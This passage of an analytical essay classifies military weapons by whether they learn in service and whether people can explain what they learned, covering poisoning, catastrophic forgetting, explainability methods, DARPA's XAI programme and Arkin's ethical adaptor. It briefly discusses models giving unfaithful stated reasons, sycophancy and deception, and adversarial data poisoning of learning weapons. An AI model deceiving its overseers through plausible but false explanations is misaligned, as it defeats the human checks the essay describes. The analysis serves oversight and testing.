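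Later assessments suggest that the US Air Force had not reached that point. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023) treats learning and reprogramming in flight as capabilities the Air Force still needs to build. In November 2024 the commander of the Spectrum Warfare Wing said of AI-driven electronic warfare, "I just don't see that we're there yet" (*Air Force Electronic Warfare Chief Sees Limits to AI*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

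Since then, AI models have run in flight on an F-16's radar warning receiver, according to Shephard Media's *Raytheon completes flight test on AI-powered radar system for fourth-generation aircraft* (2025). In July 2026 L3Harris (2026) announced that uncrewed aircraft had detected, analysed and responded to electromagnetic threats on a live test range without human intervention. But a frozen model could do all of this, and the companies described running their software in flight, not training it there. Armed forces keep much of their electronic warfare secret, so a learning jammer may already be in service somewhere, but there is no good public evidence of one.

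Karen Zita Haigh, an engineer who has worked on these systems for several defence companies, describes how learning in flight could work. A large neural network can't learn from a single example during a mission, so Haigh (2026), in *Cognitive RF Systems*, proposes training it beforehand, freezing nearly all of it and retraining only a small final part in the air. In simplified form:

**scores = *W* × *h*(signal)**

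Here *h* is the frozen network, which turns a raw signal into a short list of numbers describing it. *W* is the final part, which turns those numbers into a score for each possible label, such as "air-defence radar" or "fishing boat". Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In flight, the update step changes only *W*.

This limits what the system can learn. If *h* gives two signals the same numbers, no change to *W* can make the system label them differently. The restriction does much less to limit the harm, because *W* produces the final label. A bad update to this small part could still swap the labels "fishing boat" and "air-defence radar".

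A system that learns in service gets its data from its own sensors, which often supply only a few examples. Haigh wants systems that can learn from a single observation, because a rare enemy signal may be deadly the first time it appears. That is a good reason to learn quickly, but the system may have no second observation to check the first against.

During a mission, nobody approves each update. People can only approve the learning procedure and its limits in advance, so Haigh wants testers to assess the procedure as well as the model. To reverse a change, the system could store its original parameters and reload them on command or when a measurement goes outside a set range, though this would not undo an attack already carried out. But a command needs a working radio link, which Haigh says these systems may not have, and an automatic trigger catches only the problems its designers anticipated.

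### Forgetting, feedback, poisoned data and fleet drift

A model can forget what it learned earlier when it learns something new. In training, one correction for a fishing boat stopped the imagined drone from attacking air-defence radars. Engineers call a severe case catastrophic forgetting. The same thing could happen in flight. With *w* at 0.23 and a threshold of 0.6, one more update on a fishing boat's signal would lower *w* to about 0.14, and the drone would ignore air-defence radars again. The update would not improve its handling of fishing boats, which was already correct.

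Larger models usually degrade less abruptly, but their parameters also serve many skills. Engineers can mix old examples into the new training, or penalise changes to parameters that matter for old skills. Both methods take memory or computing power, which are limited on a small drone.

The fishing-boat example also assumes that the drone was given the right answer. In flight nobody labels the signals, so the system has to judge by what happens after it acts. BLADE was supposed to use changes in the enemy's transmissions to work out whether its jamming had succeeded. But a radio may go quiet because the jamming worked or because the soldier finished talking. The problem is worse for an attack drone, because a fishing boat's radar goes silent after a hit just as an air-defence radar does. A drone that counts silence as success will therefore learn to attack boats.

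A system's actions also determine what it can learn about. Suppose a jammer tries two techniques once each. Technique A works 60% of the time and B works 80% of the time, but A happens to succeed and B happens to fail. If the jammer always uses the technique with the better record, it will never try B again, because B's recorded success rate is zero and A's will stay above zero. The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing an option that looks worse to learn more about it. This is tolerable for a jammer, but for a drone with a warhead it would mean attacking something partly to find out whether it was a good target, and it is hard to see how any commander could allow that.

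An adversary can feed the system misleading data, which engineers call poisoning. An ordinary decoy wastes one attack, but poisoned data can change how the weapon responds long afterwards. One defence is to reject examples that look very different from the training data, but this could also reject real new threats, which are the reason for learning in flight. Poisoning can also affect retraining between missions. People can screen that data first, but with millions of frames they would still miss some poisoned examples.

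Units that learn separately also stop being copies of one another. If an army buys twenty of the drones and tests one thoroughly, the test is evidence about how the other nineteen will behave as long as all of them are frozen. Once they learn in flight, the drone that met a fishing boat has *w* at 0.14 and the drone that flew inland still has it at 0.23, though the two look identical. After ten updates each, the army could have two hundred versions to track. Retraining between missions can also produce a mixed fleet, but engineers made each of those versions and can number them.

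Drones that learn separately become inconsistent with one another. Sharing updates across the fleet would keep them alike, provided they could communicate, but it would also spread one drone's mistake, or one successful poisoning, to all the others. The whole fleet could then fail in the same way.

### Fixed parameters and changing memory

Some systems can change their behaviour a great deal without changing any parameters. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, responds to everything in its context, meaning the text it has been given so far. If someone adds an instruction or a few worked examples to the context, its answers change while the model itself stays the same. Other systems keep a separate memory and look things up in it:

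**action = *f*(parameters, memory, input)**

Suppose engineers freeze the radar-hunting drone's parameters but let it keep a log. Whenever somebody shoots at the drone, it records the signals it was receiving and then treats similar signals as hostile. After a few flights past a harbour where soldiers shoot at drones, the log contains the fishing fleet's radar signals, and the drone attacks a boat. This drone fits the definition of a frozen system, but it also fits the definition of a system that learns, because experience has made a lasting change in how it responds to signals.

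It makes more sense to classify the drone by how long its memory lasts and who writes to it. If the memory is blank at the start of every mission, the drone has only adapted. Many trackers, for example, store what one truck looks like and then discard that information. If people revise the memory between flights, as the US Air Force does with mission data files, the drone belongs with systems that people update between missions. If the drone writes its own entries and keeps them, it belongs with in-service learning, even if its makers say its parameters are frozen.

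The replay test needs a small change to detect learning stored in the drone's memory. Engineers might wipe that memory when they return the drone to its starting condition, and the drone would then appear never to have learned. They should replay the recording twice, once with the memory wiped and once with it intact. If the drone behaves differently in the two replays, the memory has changed how it responds, and they can then check whether the memory is kept for the next mission.

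When a weapon learns by adding entries to a memory, engineers can delete a bad entry, which is far easier than finding the effect of one bad example among millions of parameters. New entries also don't overwrite what the model learned in training. But they can still change how the model behaves, and an enemy can fill the memory with misleading entries just as it can poison training data. Two drones with separate memories will also come to behave differently. A commander who wants a weapon to stay as it was in testing therefore needs to know that its makers have frozen its memory as well as its parameters.

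## Learning people can follow and learning that is hard to explain

People can know when a weapon learned something without knowing what it learned. A drone may contain a model that nobody can understand, even if its makers froze the model years ago. A weapon that changes after every shot may be simple enough for its crew to check each change by hand. In this classification, learning is *explainable* if people can state its results, check them and relate them to how the system will behave later. It is *opaque* if they can't state the results in a form that lets them check the system's behaviour.

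### A gun and an image classifier

An imagined anti-aircraft gun has to aim ahead of a moving target, because the target keeps moving while the shell is in the air. Its software works out the distance with one formula:

**lead = *k* × target speed × flight time**

Here *k* is a correction factor that starts at 1.0. A drone crosses in front of the gun at 20 metres per second and each shell takes 0.5 seconds to reach it, so the gun aims 1.0 × 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres ahead. The shells fall 1 metre behind the drone. The software then raises *k* to 1.1, and the gun aims 11 metres ahead of the same target.

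This counts as learning, since *k* stays at 1.1 and affects every later shot. But anyone who can multiply can explain that the gun has learned to aim 10% further ahead, and can work out what it will do against a new target. If a jet crosses at 200 metres per second and the flight time is 1 second, the gun will aim 220 metres ahead instead of 200.

A change that people can read may still be wrong. Perhaps the shells fell behind because a wind was blowing against the drone's direction of travel. When the next drone crosses the other way, the same wind carries the shells 1 metre forward, so the gun should aim 9 metres ahead. Instead it aims 11 metres ahead and misses by 2 metres, whereas it would have missed by only 1 metre if it had learned nothing. An engineer could spot this mistake on paper because the formula has no term for wind. The main reason to want explainable learning is that people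 can find such mistakes before the next drone arrives.

When engineers update a neural network that labels pictures as tanks or trucks, they can print its millions of old and new weights side by side. The printout would show exactly what changed, but nobody could use it to check whether the network still recognises trucks.

Suppose a simplified model takes a million inputs, each either +1 or −1, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An update moves every weight up or down by one millionth. If every input from a picture has the same sign as the change to its weight, the score rises by 1, which could be enough to change the model's classification from truck to tank. For an unrelated picture, about half the changes push the score up and half push it down, so it typically moves by around a thousandth. Nobody can tell from a single weight which pictures the update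 affects strongly.

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, make a similar point with a formula for rent. Their first version is 2.1 × area + 0.6 × bedrooms + 500, and anyone can see that bigger apartments cost more. The second version turns area and bedrooms into two hidden quantities and computes the rent from those, which they say makes patterns much harder to see. Multiplied out, it becomes −0.48 × area − 0.96 × bedrooms + 28.6, so the rent falls as the apartment grows, which they may not have intended. This is easy to miss in the three short formulas, but a little algebra reveals it because every step is linear. Neural networks have nonlinear steps between their layers, so algebra no longer reduces them to one short formula.

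### Four words that are easy to confuse

Writers on military AI use several words in this area. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, lists explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability as parts of transparency. Usage varies a lot, but the following meanings keep the main ideas apart:

- *Interpretability* means that people can read how a system works from the system itself, as they can with the gun's formula.
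- *Explainability* means that people can give a true account, which its audience understands, of why the system did something or what it learned.
- *Traceability* means that records let people follow an action back to the inputs, software version and training data behind it.
- *Predictability* means that people can anticipate what the system will do, whether or not they know why.

A system can have any one of these without the other three. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) gives the best example of predictability alone, comparing opaque AI to combat dogs. A good handler knows when the dog will and won't behave, though nobody can read its mind. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, partly from cues he can't put into words. He doubts that a stranger would learn much from a written description of all six.

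If a drone keeps a perfect log, its actions are traceable. If it attacks a bus, an investigator can trace the attack to one picture and one software update. She still may not know why the update caused the drone to mistake the bus for a tank, or whether it would attack another bus.

A system can be interpretable without being predictable, traceable or explainable. For example, a patrol boat might pick its route with random numbers, so that the enemy can't anticipate it, and keep no record of the numbers. A programmer could read the whole program in a minute, but nobody could predict tonight's route, or trace or explain why the boat turned north at 2 a.m. yesterday.

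People can sometimes explain what a weapon did without being able to follow how it learned. Suppose a drone with no log and an unreadable network unexpectedly attacks a bus. Engineers restage the scene, remove objects one at a time and find that the drone attacks only when a lamp post behind the bus looks like a gun barrel. They can now explain the attack, though they still can't read the network or say which training data caused the problem.

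Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, connects two of these ideas, that AI should do what people expect and that it should do so for intelligible reasons. In his example of a drone mapping a network of tunnels, nobody can say in advance exactly what the drone will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that this is equally true of a soldier, or of a computer program with one fixed output for every input. He thinks people should ask whether they can predict what the drone would do *if* it met a given obstacle. This sense of predictability is more useful for weapons, since no commander can know everything a weapon will encounter.

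### Who needs the explanation

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that an explanation has to be meaningful to the person receiving it and accurate, meaning that it correctly reflects how the system produced its output. The report distinguishes this from the accuracy of the decision. A drone could come with a false account of how it correctly identified a tank, or a true account of how it mistook a bus for one.

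Accuracy and meaning can pull against each other, because a full account of a complicated system will lose most readers and a short one will leave things out. With the imagined gun there is hardly any conflict, but four people would still ask different questions about it:

- An engineer who wants to improve the gun asks how it measured the miss and why the formula ignores wind.
- A legal reviewer, who checks for the state whether a new weapon can be used lawfully, has to judge shots that nobody has fired yet. She cares less about the value 1.1 than about how far *k* can move and what stops it.
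- A commander asks where the shells will go now, and what lies a metre further ahead of the target.
- An investigator, called in after a shell hits a house, asks what *k* was at that moment and which earlier shots had moved it there.

One page of notes could answer all four. For the image classifier, an engineer might learn something from a plot of the network's internal activity, but the other three would not understand it.

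In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks whether good test results are enough for a reviewer if nobody knows how the system reached its answers. It may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same logic might later produce disastrous ones. He also worries that investigators may be unable to find out in time, or at all, what went wrong with an AI, whereas when people make mistakes, others can identify, understand and learn from them. This seems slightly generous to people, who often can't give the true reasons for their snap judgements, although a soldier can at least answer follow-up questions.

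### Wood's three groups

Wood divides military systems by how much there is to explain. Many autonomous weapons, such as radar-seeking missiles and missile defences that judge threats mainly by speed and heading, contain no AI, and Wood considers explainability irrelevant to them. Other systems contain AI so simple that explaining it is trivial. The remaining systems are opaque, either in practice or in principle. A system is opaque in practice if it has so many interconnected functions that only someone with unlimited patience could work through them. It is opaque in principle if there is a genuine barrier to understanding it. Wood's example is a deep neural network, whose designers can't fully track what it has learned or how it gets from inputs to outputs.

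The imagined gun belongs with the trivially explainable systems. One could argue that a single self-adjusting number isn't AI at all, but people can read the gun's rule either way.

Wood's division is useful, but a system without AI can still be hard to follow if it contains enough ordinary software. Wood says that the combat system aboard the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, was probably opaque in practice, although probably no part of it was opaque in principle. He blames the disaster on how the crew and the machine worked together, not on the opacity.

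The label "in principle" also looks too strong for neural networks. Engineers who have a copy of a network can read every weight, repeat every calculation and change any input. They lack a summary short enough to understand, which is a severe problem but a practical one. Boothby expects explainability to improve as the technology progresses. If it does, a network that is opaque today might not be opaque in ten years, even if its weights stay the same. So it makes more sense to judge opacity by the methods people currently have than to treat it as a permanent property of the machine.

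Wood expects most military AI in the near future to be fairly simple. *Algorithmic fog of war*, a legal article on opaque weapons, gives a reason to expect more opacity. Engineers first automated tasks with clear rules, because those rules were the easiest to write down. As armed forces use machines to classify and prioritise targets, and to do so on cluttered ground instead of in open sky or sea, they need more flexible models, which tend to be more opaque. A city full of civilians is about the hardest environment, so if the article is right, explanations will be hardest to get where a mistake would be worst. The cheap guidance modules in Ukraine already include neural networks, so opaque components are already in use.

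To simplify his argument, Wood leaves out weapons that learn in service, so his groups describe a system at one moment. He also argues that soldiers can field opaque weapons responsibly without explanations, which is a separate issue from whether explanations exist.

### Ways to explain a trained model

Engineers have several ways to explain a trained model. Each one can give a wrong impression.

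The most direct way to make learning easy to follow is to build a readable model, such as a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, say that the most accurate methods are often the hardest to explain. They illustrate this with a graph that they call notional, so it can't show how much accuracy a particular weapon would lose by using a readable model.

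Readable models can also rely on parts that are hard to explain. A decision tree might check whether a vehicle is armoured and then whether it is moving toward our lines, which any officer could follow. But if a neural network judges from a picture whether the vehicle is armoured, the tree is only as understandable as that network.

Another method is feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. With pictures, the result is usually a heatmap that highlights the important areas. Wood describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heatmaps explain an AI system's assessments of one photograph of a dog. One shows the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky, and the other shows the evidence that it is a transverse flute, yet the two look very similar. Somebody who saw only the husky map might conclude that the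 system had learned to recognize huskies, but the map shows only which areas mattered, not how the system used them.

Feature attribution can fail even when the arithmetic is correct. Take a model that recognises tanks with this rule:

**score = the smaller of 1 and (barrel + tracks)**

Each feature counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. A picture shows a tank with both a barrel and tracks, so the sum is 2 and the score is 1. To measure how much each feature contributes, an engineer removes one at a time and checks how far the score falls. The score stays at 1 whether she removes the barrel or the tracks. She would conclude that neither feature mattered, even though they are the only two the model uses.

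A related method, which DARPA calls model induction, treats the model as a black box. Engineers vary the inputs, record the outputs and fit a simpler, readable model to the results. This works on almost any model, but the simpler one may match the original closely on the inputs the engineers tried and poorly on others.

People often find examples and counterfactuals easier to understand. An example-based explanation shows training pictures similar to the one the model has just classified. This can mislead an officer, who may see that all the pictures contain tanks and assume the model matched them for that reason, when it matched them because they all contain snow. A counterfactual describes what would have changed the decision, for example that the drone would not have attacked if the lamp post had been elsewhere.

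Druce and colleagues found two problems with counterfactuals. People want them in everyday terms, but models work with raw inputs. If a vision system misses a pedestrian, a useful explanation might be that it would have detected him in brighter clothes. But the system's only inputs are pixels, and experiments on pixels can lead to false conclusions about clothes. There are also usually too many counterfactuals. Druce and colleagues borrow a philosophers' example in which flowers die because nobody watered them. The flowers would have lived if the gardener had watered them, or if the Queen of England had, but people want to hear only about the gardener. Nobody has a general way to automate the choice of which counterfactual to give.

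Finally, engineers can search a network's internal representations, the patterns of activity inside it, for ones that correspond to concepts such as "gun barrel". But a network can contain information without using it. Engineers might find a pattern that appears whenever there is a red cross on a vehicle's roof and conclude that the drone spares ambulances, when the pattern has no effect on which vehicles it attacks. To rule this out, they have to change the pattern, or the red cross itself, and see whether the decision changes. The team that included Druce and colleagues took roughly this approach in a system called CAMEL. According to Gunning and Aha, CAMEL looks for concepts that people have defined, then includes or removes them to measure their effect. It can't find concepts that people haven't defined.

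### What DARPA's programme found

Military researchers did much to popularise explainable AI. DARPA planned its programme in 2015, began the research in 2017 and finished in 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*. Eleven teams built systems that could explain themselves, and another team studied the psychology of explanation. They worked on two kinds of problem: an intelligence analyst deciding which of an AI system's recommendations to follow up, and an operator deciding which missions to give to an autonomous system.

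Gunning and Aha describe a fairly demanding evaluation plan. The experiments compared users who received full, partial or no explanations, and included a control condition with a standard system that gave no explanations. The evaluators planned to ask users whether the explanations were clear and useful, and to test whether users could predict what the system would do, did the task better and trusted the system when they should. Users would probably rate a pleasant but false explanation highly, even though it would probably do badly on the other measures.

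Druce and colleagues, who built CAMEL, report that they began by training an AI agent to play Amidar, an old Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent played well and seemed to dodge enemies at the last moment. The team wanted explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would have kept going if the enemy had not been there." But their software produced nothing sensible, and they spent a long time looking for the bug.

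Eventually the team suspected the agent instead. They removed some or all of the enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player to new positions. The agent's score fell sharply every time, even when the changes made the game easier. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations without learning any general rule about enemies. The team called its actions "fundamentally unexplainable" and compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so.

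The agent had learned no general rule that a better heatmap could have revealed, which makes this a different kind of opacity from the one most people have in mind. The failed explanations were still useful, because they led the team to a weakness that did not show in the agent's ordinary scores. A drone that had memorised its test range in the same way could pass every test there and fail elsewhere.

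Training on more varied situations helped. In another game, CoinRun, the team trained agents on 10,000 variants, then tested them on new ones. Agents trained with one common algorithm handled 90% of the new variants, while agents trained with the algorithm from the Amidar experiment handled 80%.

The team's main study used a small custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Players could choose when to use an AI helper that performed well in some situations and badly in others. After they received CAMEL's explanations, they understood the helper better and scored better with it. The team found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. These results are encouraging, but the team was testing its own system, and players studied the explanations after the game because the AI was too complex to explain in real time. An earlier version of the task was too complicated to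 explain to non-experts in about an hour. Players arrived with badly mistaken ideas about the helper, which the team thinks came partly from years of playing against commercial game AI.

### Whether explanations are true

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects how the system produced its output. Phillips and colleagues call this explanation accuracy. They wrote in 2021 that researchers had standard ways to measure the accuracy of a system's decisions but were still developing ways to measure the accuracy of its explanations.

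In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) call the existing methods of evaluating explanations ad hoc, including measures of "fidelity". They say that most studies simply survey users to compare a new kind of explanation with none. Using an AI assistant that taught people chess, they argue that most explanations make users more satisfied whether or not the explanations are correct. If so, drone operators' praise for their system's explanations is very weak evidence that those explanations are true. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), an earlier survey of the field, analysed 97 papers that had tested explanations on people but found such tests rather sparse.

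A false explanation can do more harm than no explanation. Wood points out that soldiers who have seen a system perform well may start to treat its explanations as justifications for attacking, and then fail to notice a bad one. They would also have only seconds to read an explanation in combat.

Reasons that a model states in words, as language models do, need particular care because a model can learn to produce reasons that sound right without learning to report how it reached its answer. Gunning and Aha mention an early proposal to adapt image-captioning software into a second network that writes explanations for the first network's answers without identifying the features the first network uses. The second network could learn to write "tank, because of the gun barrel and tracks" under every picture that the first labels a tank, even when the first was responding to snow.

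Engineers can test the reasons a model gives for its answers by planting a clue. They mark some of the test pictures in a way that gives away the expected answer, then check whether the model's answers follow the mark. If the answers follow the mark but the stated reasons include only barrels and tracks, the reasons are unfaithful. A model that passes may still give unfaithful reasons in other cases, because the test covers only the clues that engineers thought to plant.

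This matters for a proposal that Salmanowitz (2018) made in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, while DARPA's programme was under way, that a weapon could attack only if its own explanation met certain criteria. The rule might be a valuable safeguard if the explanations were faithful, but otherwise it would select for attacks with good-sounding reasons, whether or not they were lawful. By 2026 Boothby, writing for the Lieber Institute, was including sycophancy and deception by the AI among the faults that testers should look for, and a tester who has to check for deception can hardly rely on the system's explanations of its own behaviour.

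### Explaining a decision and explaining what was learned

Most of these methods explain one decision at a time, but when a weapon learns, people may also ask what has changed since they last tested it. For the gun, the two explanations are almost the same. It aimed 11 metres ahead because the target's speed was 20, the flight time was 0.5 and *k* was 1.1. Everything the gun has learned is in *k*, however many corrections went into it. A crew that knows *k* doesn't need the history of corrections to predict the next shot, though an investigator might want it.

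For the image classifier, a faithful explanation of one decision may reveal almost nothing about what an update changed. Engineers might establish that the network labelled a vehicle a tank because of its gun barrel, but the version before the update might have done the same. The update could have changed how the network responds to ambulances, and an explanation of a picture with no ambulance in it would not show that.

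Overall accuracy may not reveal such changes either. Suppose the old and new versions each label 1,000 test pictures as either tanks or trucks, and each gets 50 wrong. If they get the same 50 wrong, the update changed none of the answers. But if they have no errors in common, the update changed 100 answers, even though accuracy stayed at 95%.

A better way to find out what the network learned is to run both versions on the same pictures and study the ones they label differently. The engineers might notice that the new version labels trucks with snow on their roofs as tanks. To check that the network learned this, they can collect new pictures of snowy trucks and predict how each version will label them. If the predictions are correct, people can follow at least this part of what the network learned. It may have learned other things that none of the pictures revealed.

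Explanations of individual updates don't necessarily explain their combined effect, either. One update might teach the network to ignore snow, and the next might undo half of that while correcting a mistake about buses, because both change the same weights. Engineers therefore need to compare the current version with the last tested version, not only the previous one. They can do this between missions if they kept the tested version and have time to run both on the test pictures. If a weapon learns in flight, it may be impossible to make the comparison until the weapon lands, even if it gives an accurate reason for every shot.

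## Sorting real and imagined weapons by both measures

Combining the two measures gives five classes, because a weapon that has learned nothing has no learning to explain. The table below follows from the distinctions already drawn.

| Class | What happens to the learned rules in service | Can people state and check what it learned? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | There are none, because people wrote every rule | Nothing to explain | A landmine's pressure plate |
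| Learned before fielding, explainable | They stay fixed | Yes | The imagined radar-hunting drone, frozen with *w* at 0.23 |
| Learned before fielding, opaque | They stay fixed | No | A frozen neural network that recognises tanks |
| Learns in service, explainable | They change during use | Yes | The imagined anti-aircraft gun that adjusts *k* |
| Learns in service, opaque | They change during use | No | A neural network that retrains itself in flight |

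Between-mission retraining doesn't need its own row, because each version stays fixed during a mission and so counts as learned before fielding. But this means classifying each version of a weapon separately. If engineers retrain a drone every week, somebody has to classify it 52 times a year, and an update that replaces a decision tree with a neural network would move the drone from explainable to opaque.

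### Where real weapons fit

Most weapons now in service probably belong in the no-learning class. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Weapons Systems* (Chakour, 2022), a survey for the US Department of Defense, describes conventional American weapons as mostly automated systems that follow preprogrammed rules.

Close-in naval guns, such as the American Phalanx, shoot down missiles about to hit a ship. According to Wood, these guns usually contain no AI. Such a gun could track its own shells and correct its aim during a burst without learning, provided it discarded the correction afterwards. Outsiders can't easily rule out exceptions, because navies don't publish the software and an upgrade could add a trained component without any outward sign.

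The Harpy, an Israeli drone that finds and attacks radars, probably belongs in the same class. Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote in 2017 that loitering weapons were the only offensive type known to find and attack targets by themselves, and that people set the flight time, area and category of target in advance. If the Harpy compares signals with a stored list, it learns nothing, even if its crew loads a new list before every flight. If its maker trained a model to tell radars apart, the drone learned before it was fielded, though it would look the same from the ground.

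The best public evidence of opaque learning in weapons comes from the cheap guidance modules used in Ukraine, which contain neural networks. Boulanin and Verbruggen still called machine learning in weapons experimental in 2017, so weapons have entered this class quickly. The tracking software can be classified even when the pilot picks the target. Russia's V2U may use similar software, though Ukrainian intelligence reports don't establish whether its parameters stay fixed. Calling these drones opaque is partly an inference from the kind of model they use, because nobody has published a serious attempt to explain one of those models.

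The learning jammer that Lockheed Martin tested for DARPA can't be sorted by either measure, because the company hasn't said whether the jammer kept anything it learned after a flight, and outsiders don't know whether its engineers could read what it had learned. Companies also have reasons to describe the same product differently, since "learns in minutes" appeals to a buyer and "fixed and fully tested" appeals to a lawyer. It's better to leave a weapon's class open when nobody outside the company can check such claims.

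So neither class of weapon that learns during use has a well-documented example in service. The most detailed public design for such a weapon comes from a university laboratory.

### Arkin's ethical adaptor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin began a project for the US Army Research Office in 2006. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), he describes one of its goals as an artificial "conscience" that would keep a robot within the laws of war and its rules of engagement.

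One part of the design, the ethical governor, checks each attack before it happens. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) explain in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that the governor blocks any attack that breaks a prohibition or that no rule requires. In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside an approved kill zone. The aircraft's control software ordered an attack, but the governor treated the cemetery as a protected cultural site, blocked the attack and reported the reason. The governor doesn't learn, which *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) counts as a fault because people have to make every adjustment.

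The ethical adaptor does change with experience. After each attack, the robot estimates the harm from its sensors and from reports by people on the ground, then compares the estimate with the harm it predicted. If the harm was significantly worse, the adaptor adds to a running score called guilt. Arkin and colleagues make clear that this is only a number and the robot feels nothing. The adaptor disables each type of weapon on board when the score passes that weapon's limit, which is lower for more destructive weapons. At the maximum score it disables all of them, and the robot can do only unarmed work such as reconnaissance. The score can't fall until people have reviewed the mission, unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

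Leaving out two adjustment terms that play no part in the published example, the formula is:

**added guilt = *a* × (weight₁ × harm₁ + weight₂ × harm₂ + …)**

Here *a* is 1 for a mission of low military importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. Each civilian casualty has a weight of 1. Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance justified have a weight of 50, and excessive damage to civilian buildings has a weight of 25. Any friendly casualty sets the score to the maximum.

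In the example, an unmanned helicopter carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun on a mission of medium importance. It bombs an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians, but two civilians die and a nearby building is badly damaged. The designers count each wrong prediction as an error of one step, so the added guilt is 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75. This exceeds the limit for the bombs, so the adaptor disables them. The helicopter attacks its next target with Hellfires, and more civilians die. Guilt reaches its maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables the remaining weapons.

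Anyone with a calculator can follow this, so the adaptor is clearly explainable. Whether it counts as learning is less clear. Arkin and colleagues call it an adaptive learning function, and the change affects every later target until people review it. But if the review resets the score to zero, very little of the experience survives the mission. They also planned for the review to turn mistakes into new permanent prohibitions, which would clearly be learning, but they had not built that part. The adaptor probably barely qualifies as a system that learns in service and is explainable.

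Its best feature is that every update removes options:

**actions allowed after an update ⊆ actions allowed before it**

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. A commander who knows what the robot could do at launch therefore knows the outer limit of what it can do later, however badly the updates go. A commander using the imagined radar-hunting drone has no such assurance, because an update that raises *w* could add fishing boats to its targets.

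Removing options doesn't correct the mistake that caused the harm, though. The helicopter's predictions were wrong twice, and the adaptor made the next weapon smaller without improving the predictions. The formula also adds points mainly for harm the robot didn't predict. Twenty civilian deaths that the robot predicted, and that the target's importance justified, would add at most 15 points on this mission. On a mission of high importance, the same bombing would have added 38.5 points instead of 57.75. Arkin and colleagues say all these numbers are arbitrary placeholders, so the objection is more to the formula's structure than to its values.

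Both parts of the design also depend on the robot recognising what it sees. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone could ensure this when fighters may not wear uniforms and even people find it hard to tell fighters from civilians. Arkin and colleagues concede that recognition was not yet accurate enough in most situations. If a neural network does the recognising, the readable rules depend on an opaque process. If the robot's sensors miss civilian deaths, those deaths will not add to its score unless somebody reports them.

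People can loosen the restrictions, even though the adaptor can't. According to *Communications of the ACM*, two people would have to sign off to override a robot's refusal to use a weapon, and military lawyers would receive a message for later review. Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots* reports only simulation results for the adaptor.

### Two guns with identical test results

Suppose a navy tests two guns that defend ships against missiles. The first follows an engineer's rule to fire at anything flying below 50 metres and approaching faster than 250 metres per second. The second uses a frozen neural network. The navy tests both on 3,000 recorded flights, and they make the same decision every time. The first gun belongs in the no-learning class, and the second belongs among opaque systems that learned before fielding. Since their decisions were identical, a reader could fairly ask why the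 distinction matters.

They have done the same thing 3,000 times, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the guns disagree in a share *p* of all situations, then:

**chance of no disagreement in *n* independent tests = (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 agreements in a row is about 5%, so the tests make a disagreement rate that high unlikely. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 74%, so the tests would probably miss it. At that rate, a fleet that tracks 100,000 objects a year would have about ten disagreements a year. The calculation also assumes that the test flights resemble the ones the guns will meet at sea, but they may not in a war.

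The classes differ in what people can find out about a gun's behaviour in situations they haven't tested. An officer who reads the written rule can work out that the gun will fire at a damaged friendly jet coming home low at 300 metres per second, so she can tell the pilots to climb. Nobody can read the opaque gun's network and find out what it would do. That gun may well hold its fire, in which case it is the better one. The classification identifies the gun whose untested behaviour people can work out on paper, but it doesn't rank the two by safety.

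Wood says that reliable prediction in the situations where soldiers plan to use a weapon may be enough for responsible use. If the tests covered those situations, the difference between the guns would matter much less.

### Fixed targeting with learning navigation

A weapon can also belong to more than one class. Chakour lists navigation without satellite signals among the aims of research on AI for weapons, and learning would be useful there. Suppose a drone attacks only radars on a fixed list but navigates by comparing its camera pictures with a map, using software that it keeps retraining. Its targeting involves no learning, while its navigation learns in service and is probably opaque.

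The drone can't learn to attack anything new, but its navigation affects which radars come within range. After a snowfall, the navigation software might learn to mistake one valley for another, and the drone might fly 3 kilometres across a border into a neutral country that uses the same model of radar. The targeting software would then destroy one of that country's radars while working exactly as it did in testing.

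A rule against leaving the mission area wouldn't help if it relied on the learned estimate of the drone's position, because that estimate would place the drone inside the area when it was actually outside. A limit that doesn't depend on the learning software is safer. For example, if a timer shuts the drone down after 20 minutes, a drone flying at 40 metres per second with no tailwind will stay within 48 kilometres of its launch point.

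Lundgren and Wood divide an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess). Navigation isn't one of them, although it can determine what the weapon finds. It would be better to classify every function that can affect what the weapon hits, and to note which of the weapon's limits depend on a function that learns.

### A swarm of simple drones

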